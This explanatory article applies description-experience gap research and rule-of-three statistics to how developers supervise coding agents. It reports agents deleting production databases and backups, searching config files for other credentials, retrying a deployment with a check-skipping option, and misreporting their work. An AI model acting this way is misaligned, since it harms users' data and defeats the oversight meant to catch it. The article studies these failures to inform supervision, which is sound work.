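# Why developers who learn agent risk by experience underweight rare catastrophic actions

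## Learning about risk from experience and from description

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a task a developer describes, such as fixing a bug or moving a website to a new host. It works over many steps, reading and editing files, running commands and reacting to the results. The access it needs for this work also allows it to do harm. For example, an agent with permission to delete unused files from a cloud account may also be able to delete everything else in it. A catastrophic action is one that causes severe harm that is hard or impossible to undo. The standard example is deleting a production database, the live database on which a service and its users depend.

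Catastrophic actions are rare, and most developers never see one. They learn how far to trust an agent largely from their own sessions, nearly all of which end without serious harm. Psychologists have studied this way of learning with simple gambles. They found that people who learn about a risk by experiencing its outcomes one at a time tend to choose as if rare losses mattered less than they should.

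### Permission prompts and auto-approve

A permission prompt is an agent's request for the developer's approval before it takes an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that works this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time. The simplest version of auto-approve in Claude Code turns off both prompts and safety checks for all but a few actions, and developers can switch it on with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

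A newer arrangement, between these two, has a second AI model do the checking. Claude Code calls it auto mode. The code editor VS Code has a similar setting, the middle of three levels described in Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*: "Manual" prompts the developer about any action the settings do not already allow, "Assisted" prompts only about actions that a language model has declined to approve, and "Allow all" never prompts. VS Code still starts in Manual. Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, with *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In current versions, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode, so users who want to read each command have to change the mode.

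### How an agent deleted a production database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community offering free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the night of 26 February 2026, he lost its course platform because of a command that Claude Code ran. He described the loss, under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

The accident involved Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, and its `destroy` command deletes whatever that file lists. Grigorev was moving a second, smaller website to Amazon's cloud. He added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had recommended keeping the two separate. He was also working on a new laptop and had left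 the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating everything again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled expecting five or six new resources and seeing a plan for a hundred. The agent was already creating them as he realized this, because he was running it with permission checks off.

Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to the archive that held it. The agent unpacked the archive over the current state file, and Grigorev did not notice. It then proposed running `terraform destroy` because that would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one by one. That seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead. But the state file now listed the real platform, so the command deleted the database, the network, the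 servers and the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames his own over-reliance on the agent, which is a more useful explanation for thinking about supervision. He knew Terraform well enough to teach it, and he saw the command that caused the loss but did not stop it. A permission prompt at that point would have shown him a command he already thought was sensible. A prompt a few steps earlier, when the agent unpacked the archive, might have helped more. Afterwards he stopped letting the agent run Terraform and went back to reviewing each plan and running the commands himself. He also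 told Rootly that agents save too much time for him to give them up, and that he is probably still overconfident about his Terraform skills.

His is not the only case. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was testing the tool, lost data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of a small software company, PocketOS, with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. The founder said the deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had been working on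 an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine that had far wider powers than the work required. Railway recovered the data.

Smaller incidents rarely reach the press. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article of March 2026, describes some from a log that the company keeps of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches, the shared copies of code on which people are working. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic adapted five further examples from the same log:

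- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the remote branches, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a delete, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
- After a login error, an agent searched through configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for permission.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent chose the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's.
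- To share a script for debugging, an agent wrote a command that would have posted it to an outside website.
- When a deployment failed a preliminary check, an agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

In all eight accounts, the agent was pursuing a task a user had given it and went further than the user intended. None involved an attacker. Anthropic does not state how many sessions the log covers, so nobody can work out an incident rate from it.

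### Two ways to learn about a risk

A developer who reads about Grigorev's evening learns about the risk from a description, while one who has run an agent 500 times without trouble learns about it from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with vaccination. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. A doctor can read the same figures, but has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen a seizure follow. The parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine even though neither has the facts wrong.

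People make decisions from description when they have been told the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and decisions from experience when they have learned the outcomes by encountering them one at a time. The description-experience gap is the systematic difference between the choices people make in these two conditions.

To study how people learn from experience, researchers in the laboratory give them two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each button draws a payoff at random from a hidden set. *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, a 2009 review by Hertwig and Erev, distinguishes three versions of the task.

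In the free-sampling version, a person presses the buttons as often as they like, then chooses one for a single draw that counts.

With partial feedback, every press counts towards the person's earnings, and the screen shows only the payoff from the button they pressed. They therefore have to learn and earn at the same time. Someone who gets a bad payoff from a button early on may avoid it from then on and never find out that it usually pays well. Hertwig and Erev call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has jumped on a hot stove will not jump on a cold one either.

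With full feedback every press counts too, but the screen also shows what the other button would have paid.

The gap appears in all three versions, though its size varies and researchers dispute its causes. Work with a coding agent is closer to the two feedback versions than to free sampling, because each session has real consequences. How much feedback developers get depends on how they supervise. A developer who reads every approval prompt sees what the agent would have done if left alone, while one who auto-approves finds out how the session ended but may learn little about what nearly happened.

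### The 2004 experiment

Barron and Erev had earlier shown that people give rare events too little weight when they choose repeatedly and see the results. Either the repetition or learning from experience itself could have caused this. Hertwig and colleagues separated the two explanations by letting people sample the options freely before making a single choice that counted.

The participants were 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read a description of each gamble, including its odds. The other half pressed buttons to sample outcomes until they felt ready to choose. Each student faced three of six problems, so each percentage below is based on 25 people. Students received $4.50 for turning up, and each point in the gambles was worth two cents.

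One problem was a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, since 0.1 × 32 = 3.2. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled outcomes.

| First option | Second option | Rare event | Chose first option, told the odds | Chose first option, after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
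| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | Getting nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | Winning 4 | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

The fifth row mirrors the third, with a 10% chance of winning 32 instead of losing it. Here sampling made people less willing to gamble, so pressing buttons does not simply make people bolder. In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare event, good or bad, counted for less than it did for the students who read the odds. The difference averaged 36 percentage points and was statistically significant in every row but the second. The sampling group's choices also had a correlation of 0.93 with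 Barron and Erev's earlier results, which suggests that the effect comes from experience rather than repetition.

The students' choices depended heavily on which outcomes they happened to see. They stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the other 13, who saw it at least as often as its odds implied, 6 gambled (46%). That is close to the 36% among students who had read the odds, and with only 13 people the difference means little. The results from this problem alone therefore do not show whether experience changes the weight people give to a loss they have seen, or only their chance of seeing it. Hertwig and colleagues suspected both, because the second half of a student's draws predicted the final choice better than the first half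 did (75% of choices against 59%). Later studies found little or no such effect of recent draws.

### What underweighting means

Researchers call this pattern underweighting. The term comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. In this theory, each outcome counts in proportion to a "decision weight" that may differ from its probability. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices.

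Consider the choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. If a person minds losses in proportion to their size and gives the 32-point loss a weight *w*, the gamble looks better whenever *w* is below 3/32, or about 0.094. The true probability is 0.1, so a person who gambles is acting as if the loss were less likely than it is. A single choice is weak evidence of this, because the margin is thin and people may not mind losses in strict proportion to size. But chance decided which students read the odds and which sampled, or at least nothing in the design gave the two groups different attitudes to losing points, so those attitudes cannot easily explain why twice as many gambled in one group as in the other.

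Underweighting therefore describes what people choose, which may not match the probability they would state if asked. *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (Hertwig, 2011) reviews studies that asked people how often a rare event had turned up in their own draws. Their estimates were about right or a little too high. A developer could likewise give a sensible estimate of the chance that an agent will delete something vital, and still approve commands as if that chance were zero.

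### The choice that developers face

The sure loss of 3 resembles careful supervision, since reading each command takes a little time and attention in every session, even when nothing is wrong. Light supervision resembles the gamble. It saves time and usually does no harm, but once in a long while it ruins something. The comparison is imperfect because the students risked 64 cents and the researchers counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, whereas a developer may face a far smaller chance of a far larger loss.

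Light supervision can also be reasonable. Suppose careful supervision takes effort *c* per session and prevents a share *r* of the catastrophes that would happen under light supervision. If a catastrophe happens with probability *p* in a lightly supervised session and causes a loss *L*, measured in the same units as *c*, then careful supervision is worthwhile on average when *c* is less than *r* × *p* × *L*. A developer whose agent works on a disposable copy, with no route to live data, has a small *L* and can reasonably skip most prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. Most of what an agent proposes may well be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are making a mistake.

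The hard part is judging *p*. Suppose careful reading takes ten minutes a session, a catastrophe destroys 1,000 hours of work, and careful reading would prevent half of all catastrophes. Careful reading then saves time on average if *p* is above 1 in 3,000. At ten sessions a week, a developer who supervises the agent lightly and faces that risk would go nearly six years, on average, before the first catastrophe.

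## What a developer's own sessions can reveal about a rare failure

A developer who wants to estimate *p*, the chance of a catastrophe in one lightly supervised session, will probably start with their own record. If catastrophes happen once in several thousand sessions, a record of 300 sessions gives very little information about them. It can still look like a lot of evidence because it contains so many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns and that each prompt sets off around ten actions. At that pace, a developer with 300 sessions has watched the agent take some 12,000 actions.

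### The chance of a clean record

Suppose that every session has the same probability *p* of a catastrophe, independent of the other sessions. The probability of completing *n* sessions without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true risk is 1 in 3,000 per session, a developer has an 85% chance of getting through 500 sessions without a catastrophe.

The same formula gives an upper bound on *p* after a clean record. The usual method is to find the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, and to treat anything higher as implausible. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

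After 500 clean sessions, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 3/500, or about 1 in 167. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record is also compatible with a rate many times higher than 1 in 3,000.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Light supervision saves a developer 2 minutes a session. In 1 of every 10,000 lightly supervised sessions, the agent destroys 500 hours of work in a catastrophe that careful supervision would have prevented. Each developer runs 1,000 sessions a year, which is plausible for a heavy user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Martin Emde, who started 2,425 Claude Code sessions in less than a year.

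On average, light supervision loses more time than it saves. It saves 2 minutes a session, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 500 hours amounts to an average loss of 3 minutes a session. Over a year of 1,000 sessions, the developer saves about 33 hours and loses an expected 50. However, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. About nine in ten developers therefore finish the year 33 hours ahead, and nothing in their own experience suggests that they made a mistake.

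Together, 100,000 of these developers run 100 million sessions a year and have about 10,000 catastrophes. Because a few hundred developers have more than one, roughly 9,500 have at least one and the other 90,500 have none. Asking colleagues doesn't help much either, since a team of ten has a 37% chance of going the year without a catastrophe.

In this example, light supervision breaks even when *p* is 2 minutes divided by 500 hours, or 1 in 15,000. By the rule of three, lowering the upper bound on *p* to that level would take a developer 45,000 sessions without a failure, or 45 years.

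| Clean sessions | Chance of a record this clean if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound on the rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 333 |
| 5,000 | 61% | 1 in 1,667 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 45,000 | 1% | 1 in 15,000 |

### Why most developers see too few catastrophes

Averaged over everyone, the developers in the example see catastrophes at exactly the true rate, 0.1 per person per year, but hardly any individual record matches it. About 90% have none in a year and, if they go by their own record, conclude that the rate is zero. Most of the rest have one in 1,000 sessions, which is ten times the true rate.

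The number of catastrophes in *n* sessions follows a binomial distribution, which is lopsided for rare events. Its skewness is (1 − 2*p*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*)). Zero skewness means the distribution is symmetrical, and a large positive value means most people fall a little below the average while a few fall far above it. The skewness is about 0.6 for a 10% event and 20 draws, and about 3.2 for the developers in the example.

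Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, state that unless people sample forever, most will see a rare outcome less often than its true rate. This is slightly too strong. In the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, a student who pressed the risky button seven times, about half the median number of presses, had only a 48% chance of never seeing the loss, which had a 10% probability on each press. The statement holds whenever the expected number of events, *n* × *p*, is below about 0.7, because more than half of people then see none. In the worked example, *n* × *p* is 0.1 after a year and takes nearly seven years to reach 0.7.

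### What the 2018 meta-analysis found

Sampling error is the difference between how often an event occurred in a person's sample and its true probability. Wulff and colleagues gathered the original choice-by-choice data from 28 articles to measure how much of the description-experience gap sampling error explains. In the resulting 80 data sets, 4,400 people made 45,239 choices from experience and 2,208 people made 31,353 choices from description. All the experiments used the free-sampling version of the task, though in some the researchers fixed the number of draws.

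People who had sampled outcomes were 9.7 percentage points more likely than people who had read the odds to choose as if they underweighted the rare event. The difference was in this direction in 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison. The 9.7-point gap is much smaller than the 36-point gap in the 2004 experiment.

The average gap combines results from two kinds of problem. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, but it almost disappeared when they chose between two gambles.

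If careful supervision counts as a sure loss, the 20-point figure is the relevant one. But a careful reader can still miss a dangerous command, so the developer is strictly choosing between two gambles with different chances of disaster. The finding for two gambles is less secure than it looks, because two studies supplied 56% of those choices and the standard measure tracks only the rarer of two unlikely outcomes. Under a second measure, based on prospect theory, the gap for these choices was smaller but still present. The 20-point figure probably applies best where careful supervision would prevent nearly every catastrophe.

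In choices between a gamble and a sure thing, the gap also grew as the rare event became rarer. If that trend continues, developers should underweight rare events more than laboratory participants did, but the experiments included no event as rare as 1 in 10,000. In a preliminary comparison, Wulff and colleagues found a gap of similar size in partial-feedback experiments, which are closer to a developer's work.

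When people could stop whenever they liked, they took a median of 20 draws across both options, and only 14 when one option had a guaranteed outcome. In 36% of trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared in their draws. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of trials.

People generally made sensible use of the draws they had. When they had missed an outcome, a median of 89% of choices went to the option with the better average in their own sample, compared with 66% when they had seen every outcome. People who had read the odds picked the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time. Missing an outcome seems to make a choice feel easy, because one option then looks clearly better. A developer who has seen no catastrophes is in this position, because in their record light supervision has saved two minutes every time without causing any harm.

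Sampling error cannot fully explain the underweighting. Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 trials in which the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to check, which suggests that people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen.

Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, object that this comparison is still unfair. Someone who saw an event once in five draws has to infer its probability and could easily be wrong, whereas someone told that it has a 20% chance knows the probability. So they added a group who read a record of draws without making the draws. This group gave rare events less weight than people who read the true probabilities, and people who made the draws gave them less weight still. Part of the gap therefore comes from inferring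 a probability from limited evidence, and only part from experience itself. People working from samples also chose the option with the better expected payoff more often.

### When a clean record justifies trust

A clean record is evidence of safety, so a developer who relaxes after a run of good sessions is not necessarily biased. Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how strong that evidence is. The calculation starts with a prior, which is the plausibility of each possible value of *p* before the evidence comes in. It then shifts belief towards the values that make the evidence more likely.

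Klingebiel and Zhu use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *y* failures in *n* sessions, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters *y* + 1 and *n* − *y* + 1. Its mean is (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a developer with no failures should estimate *p* at 1/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 clean sessions, the estimate is 1 in 1,002. If a failure would lose 500 hours, light supervision would then lose an expected 30 minutes per session to save 2 minutes. The estimate would fall to the break-even rate of 1 in 15,000 only after 14,998 clean sessions.

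That prior implies that half of all sessions will end in catastrophe, which no sensible developer believes. Suppose instead that a developer believes the rate is about 1 in 10,000, as firmly as if that estimate came from 10,000 earlier sessions (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9,999). After *n* clean sessions, the estimate is 1/(10,000 + *n*). A clean year lowers it to 1 in 11,000, which cuts the expected loss from 3 minutes a session to 2.7. After five clean years, the estimate reaches 1 in 15,000 and light supervision breaks even.

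The developer's estimate of the catastrophe rate therefore depends mostly on their starting belief, which a year of experience barely changes. The probability of 1,000 sessions in a year without a catastrophe is 90% if catastrophes happen in 1 of 10,000 sessions and 99% if they happen in 1 of 100,000, so no one can tell those two rates apart from a single clean year. A clean year is strong evidence against much higher rates. If catastrophes happened in 1 of 100 sessions, the chance of 1,000 clean ones in a row would be about 1 in 23,000.

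How much trust is reasonable also depends on how bad a failure could be. If careful supervision would prevent every catastrophe, light supervision saves time on average when *p* is below *c*/*L*, where *c* is the time it saves per session and *L* is the time lost in a catastrophe. By the rule of three, a clean record supports light supervision when *n* is greater than 3*L*/*c*. If the worst the agent could do is destroy 5 hours of work, 450 clean sessions are enough, and the developer in the example would have those within six months. If it could destroy 500 hours, the developer would need 45,000. The same clean year can therefore justify letting an agent edit backed-up files but not giving it access to a production database.

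### Why a record is worth less than its length

These calculations all assume that *p* stays the same from session to session and that the developer would notice a failure, but either assumption could be wrong.

The first problem is that the agent changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though the absolute rates remained low. OpenAI also tested whether models could finish tasks without overwriting a user's changes. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. A developer who had used GPT-5.5 for a long time without incident could not have learned about either difference from those sessions.

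Shortly after the release, *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), an article on a personal website, collected several reports of deletions by Sol. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, reported that Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database when Sol ran destructive tests he had not asked for. A handful of reports cannot show that the update caused the deletions, and in every case the agent had full access to the machine, with no sandbox to confine it to part of the system.

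Updates can also lower the risk. OpenAI found its later model GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a failure rate of 0.8% on a test of destructive actions in production systems, down from 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

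Sessions with an old model are weaker evidence about a new one. A developer who runs 1,000 sessions a year and changes model every three months never has more than about 250 with the current model. If only those sessions count, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 83 on the failure rate. Excluding the older sessions is too strict, because successive models have a lot in common, but nobody knows how much to discount those sessions.

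An agent's permissions matter at least as much as its model. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless requests in 500 test scenarios, each with some opportunity to do more than the user had asked. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder of five files that included the only copy of a set of production passwords. Across about 7,500 runs, the agent that stops to ask before continuing overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of cases, depending on the model it used. The three more permissive agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent.

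Qu and colleagues designed the scenarios to tempt agents, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary work. They do show that developers can infer little about how a model will behave without permission prompts from its clean record with them. Developers tend to turn prompts off as they gain experience, so their earliest sessions are often the least relevant.

The work developers do with agents also changes over time. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. This category includes deploying and configuring systems, where a mistake is more likely to reach live users than one made while writing a new function. A developer whose work shifts in this direction faces a higher *p* than they would estimate from their old sessions.

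Sessions are also not independent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a developer visibly objected to something an agent had done. The chance of an objection in a session was 52% if there had been one in the previous session on the same project, and 34% if there had not. If catastrophes cluster in the same way, a developer learns less about them from 1,000 sessions on one trouble-free project than from 1,000 sessions spread over many projects.

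Finally, some harm goes unnoticed. An agent that uploads a login token to the wrong place, as one of Anthropic's did, may finish its task without any error. The developer counts the session as a success and may never connect it with a break-in months later. In Qu and colleagues' tidying scenario, three of the four agents deleted the file of passwords. A user would have seen a tidy folder and discovered the loss only when they next needed a password. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), another set of tests for coding agents, found that they often crossed file and system boundaries while appearing to complete the task. The agent's summary may not reveal the harm either. Tang and colleagues found that 23% of the problems they identified involved an agent misreporting its work.

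If a developer notices only a share *d* of catastrophes, the chance of an apparently clean record is (1 − *dp*)ⁿ, and the rule of three's upper bound on *p* rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). Noticing half of them doubles the bound, and noticing one in ten multiplies it by ten. For leaked secrets, *d* may be close to zero, so even a very long clean record would be almost no evidence that leaks are rare.

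### What is known about base rates

One developer's record is too short to estimate the rate of a rare failure, but the pooled records of many developers would be long enough. In the worked example, 100,000 developers suffer about 10,000 catastrophes a year, enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent if someone counted them all. Calculating the rate would also require a count of the sessions, actions or users in which a catastrophe could have occurred. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rate of catastrophic actions per coding-agent session.

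Several collections count incidents but not the total number of sessions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents, including the DataTalks.Club deletion. Coding agents account for 67 of them, more than any other category, but that may only be because people use coding agents more or report on them more. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines 30 public incidents with coding agents in detail and states that they "cannot say how often anything happens."

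Companies that sell agents are better placed to work out a rate, but the figures they have released measure other things:

- Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its programming interface were irreversible. Its example is sending an email to a customer, so most of these actions were probably what the user wanted.
- In August 2026 Anthropic reported production-level harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. It had looked only at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and did not state what share of all sessions that was. If they had flagged 1 manually approved session in 100, the 6.3% would mean harm in about 1 in 1,600 such sessions, not counting harm that the systems missed. If they had flagged 1 in 1,000, it would mean about 1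 in 16,000.
- According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. One session can contain dozens of outputs, and getting around a restriction need not cause any harm.

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate per session. They analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects, using a language model to find places where a developer had corrected or objected to the agent. The model then classified the damage in each of the 16,118 cases that passed a second check. In 90.5% of them, the only damage was extra work for the developer or lost trust. Damage was hard to reverse in 11 cases, or about 1 for every 1,870 sessions.

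That figure is rough. With only 11 cases, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 3,700. The language model's severity ratings matched human experts' ratings only 64% of the time, so a few mistakes could change the count considerably. The logs came from developers who had chosen to make them public, and the method could not detect harm that nobody objected to. But most of the 11 cases it did find were probably not catastrophes in the sense used here. In one, an agent published a release without confirmation, and in another, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

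Even at 1 in 1,870, about 59% of developers who run 1,000 sessions a year would see no such damage in a year. The rate for something as serious as losing a production database is presumably lower, but no one has published data on how much lower. The worked example's rate of 1 in 10,000 could easily be ten times too high or too low.

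## Why a failure in memory still counts for too little

In the worked example, about one developer in ten has a catastrophe during the year, usually just one. Over 1,000 sessions, light supervision has then saved that developer 2 minutes a session but lost an average of 30. A developer who went by that record would start supervising carefully at once. But in laboratory experiments, people often keep choosing as if a rare loss hardly mattered, even after seeing it about as often as its odds imply.

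### When people have seen the true odds

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory*, argued that the gap in the 2004 experiment came almost entirely from students who saw the rare event too seldom. If so, a large enough sample should close the gap. But the meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues found a gap even in trials where people had seen roughly the true frequencies. Other researchers have tested the idea by making people take more draws.

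Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, gave the six problems from 2004 to students in Basel. Students who could stop when they liked took a median of 11 draws, and their choices differed by an average of 27 percentage points from those of people who had read the odds. With stakes ten times higher, another group took 33 draws, and the difference fell to 13 points. A third group had to take 100 draws. They missed the rare event in only 10% of samples, but the difference was still 17 points. The difference varied by problem. When the choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, 70% of the students who took 100 draws gambled, compared with 63% of those who had read the odds, a difference that chance could easily explain.

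Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed sampling error by having students in Boston draw every ball from two boxes of 100, each ball marked with a payoff. The students had pencil and paper to keep a tally, and then chose a box for one draw that counted. One box offered a small chance of a large prize (10% for $40 or 20% for $20). The other offered a likelier, smaller prize that each student had earlier judged about equally attractive. Of these students, 38% chose the box with the large prize, compared with 56% of those who had read the odds.

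Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They varied several features of the task separately, including whether the draws matched the true odds, whether people knew they had seen the whole deck, and whether they had a record of their draws. The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Seeing the rare event too seldom was the only feature that produced a significant gap by itself. The others moved choices in the same direction, but by amounts chance could explain.

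Cubitt and colleagues also estimated decision weights, allowing for each person's attitude to money. When the draws matched the true odds, people generally gave rare events more weight than their probabilities warranted. Some earlier studies of this kind had found overweighting, some underweighting and some neither. The weighting may depend on details of the task. In *How to change the weight of rare events in decisions from experience*, which reports four experiments with 489 people, it depended on whether participants knew the value of the outcomes while they were sampling.

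A developer who learns from experience can give a rare loss less weight than someone who has read the odds, yet still more than its probability warrants. That developer would supervise too carefully. The evidence that people give rare losses less weight than their true probability warrants comes mainly from experiments in which people choose repeatedly and bear the result of each choice. Barron and Ursino cite a direct comparison by Camilleri and Newell, which found strong underweighting in repeated choice but not in free sampling.

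### Repeated choices with feedback

Barron and Erev (2003) asked 24 people per problem to choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons, with feedback only on the button they pressed. When the options were a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, 60% of choices went to the gamble, although it lost slightly more on average. When the same amounts were gains, only 27% of choices went to the gamble, the same pattern as in the 2004 experiment.

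Someone who presses the risky button 240 times will see the loss about 24 times, so failing to see it is not a plausible reason for underweighting it. Barron and Ursino reanalyzed the data for only the people who had seen the rare event at a rate within one standard deviation of its true rate. Eleven of the 24 people in the loss problem remained, and they gambled in 67% of their choices. In the problem with the rare win, this restriction raised the share of gambles from 27% to 43%. Sampling error therefore explained some of the underweighting of the win but apparently none of the underweighting of the loss, although 11 people is a small group.

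Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, ruled out the possibility that these participants were just unsure of the odds. They gave 125 students 30 problems, with every payoff and nearly every probability on the screen. The students made five choices in each problem without seeing any results, then 20 more with feedback on both options. Their pay depended on one choice picked at random at the end.

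Feedback changed participants' choices even when they could learn nothing about the odds from it. When they could take 1 point for sure or a 1% chance of 100, they chose the gamble in 47% of the early choices and 39% of the later ones. In a similar problem with a guaranteed minimum payoff, the share fell from 55% to 43%. When they chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 5% chance of losing 20, which have the same average, they gambled in 63% of the choices with feedback.

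Erev and colleagues also tested a group of 29 students who had feedback from the start. They began giving less weight to rare events right after their first choice. The main group gave rare events slightly more weight over its five choices without feedback. The shift therefore seems to come from seeing outcomes rather than from repeating the choice. A developer who knew the exact catastrophe rate could still come to supervise an agent less as good sessions accumulated.

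The effect has a limit, because people do notice averages when they are far enough apart. In one problem, students chose between 19 points for sure and a gamble that won 20 points nine times in ten and lost 20 otherwise. The gamble averages only 16 points, and students kept preferring the sure 19 even though the gamble beat it 90% of the time. In the worked example, the averages differ by only a minute a session, which is tiny beside a possible loss of 500 hours, so a developer would probably struggle to notice the difference.

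### The small-samples model

A common explanation for these results is reliance on small samples, which means choosing by a few remembered outcomes instead of the whole record. The simplest version of the model has three steps:

1. For each option, recall *k* past outcomes at random. The same outcome can come up more than once.
2. Average the recalled outcomes for each option.
3. Choose the option with the better average.

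Suppose a person can choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. If *k* is 10 or less, recalling even one loss brings the gamble's average down to −3.2 or lower, so the sure option looks better. If the person recalls no losses, the gamble averages zero and looks better. The person therefore gambles with probability 0.9ᵏ. In the version with a rare win, the person gambles only if they recall at least one win, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

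With *k* = 4, the model predicts people will gamble in 66% of choices in the loss problem and 34% in the win problem. Barron and Erev's participants gambled in 60% and 27%. Both rates are slightly lower than predicted, possibly because bad early results put some people off the gamble (the hot-stove effect).

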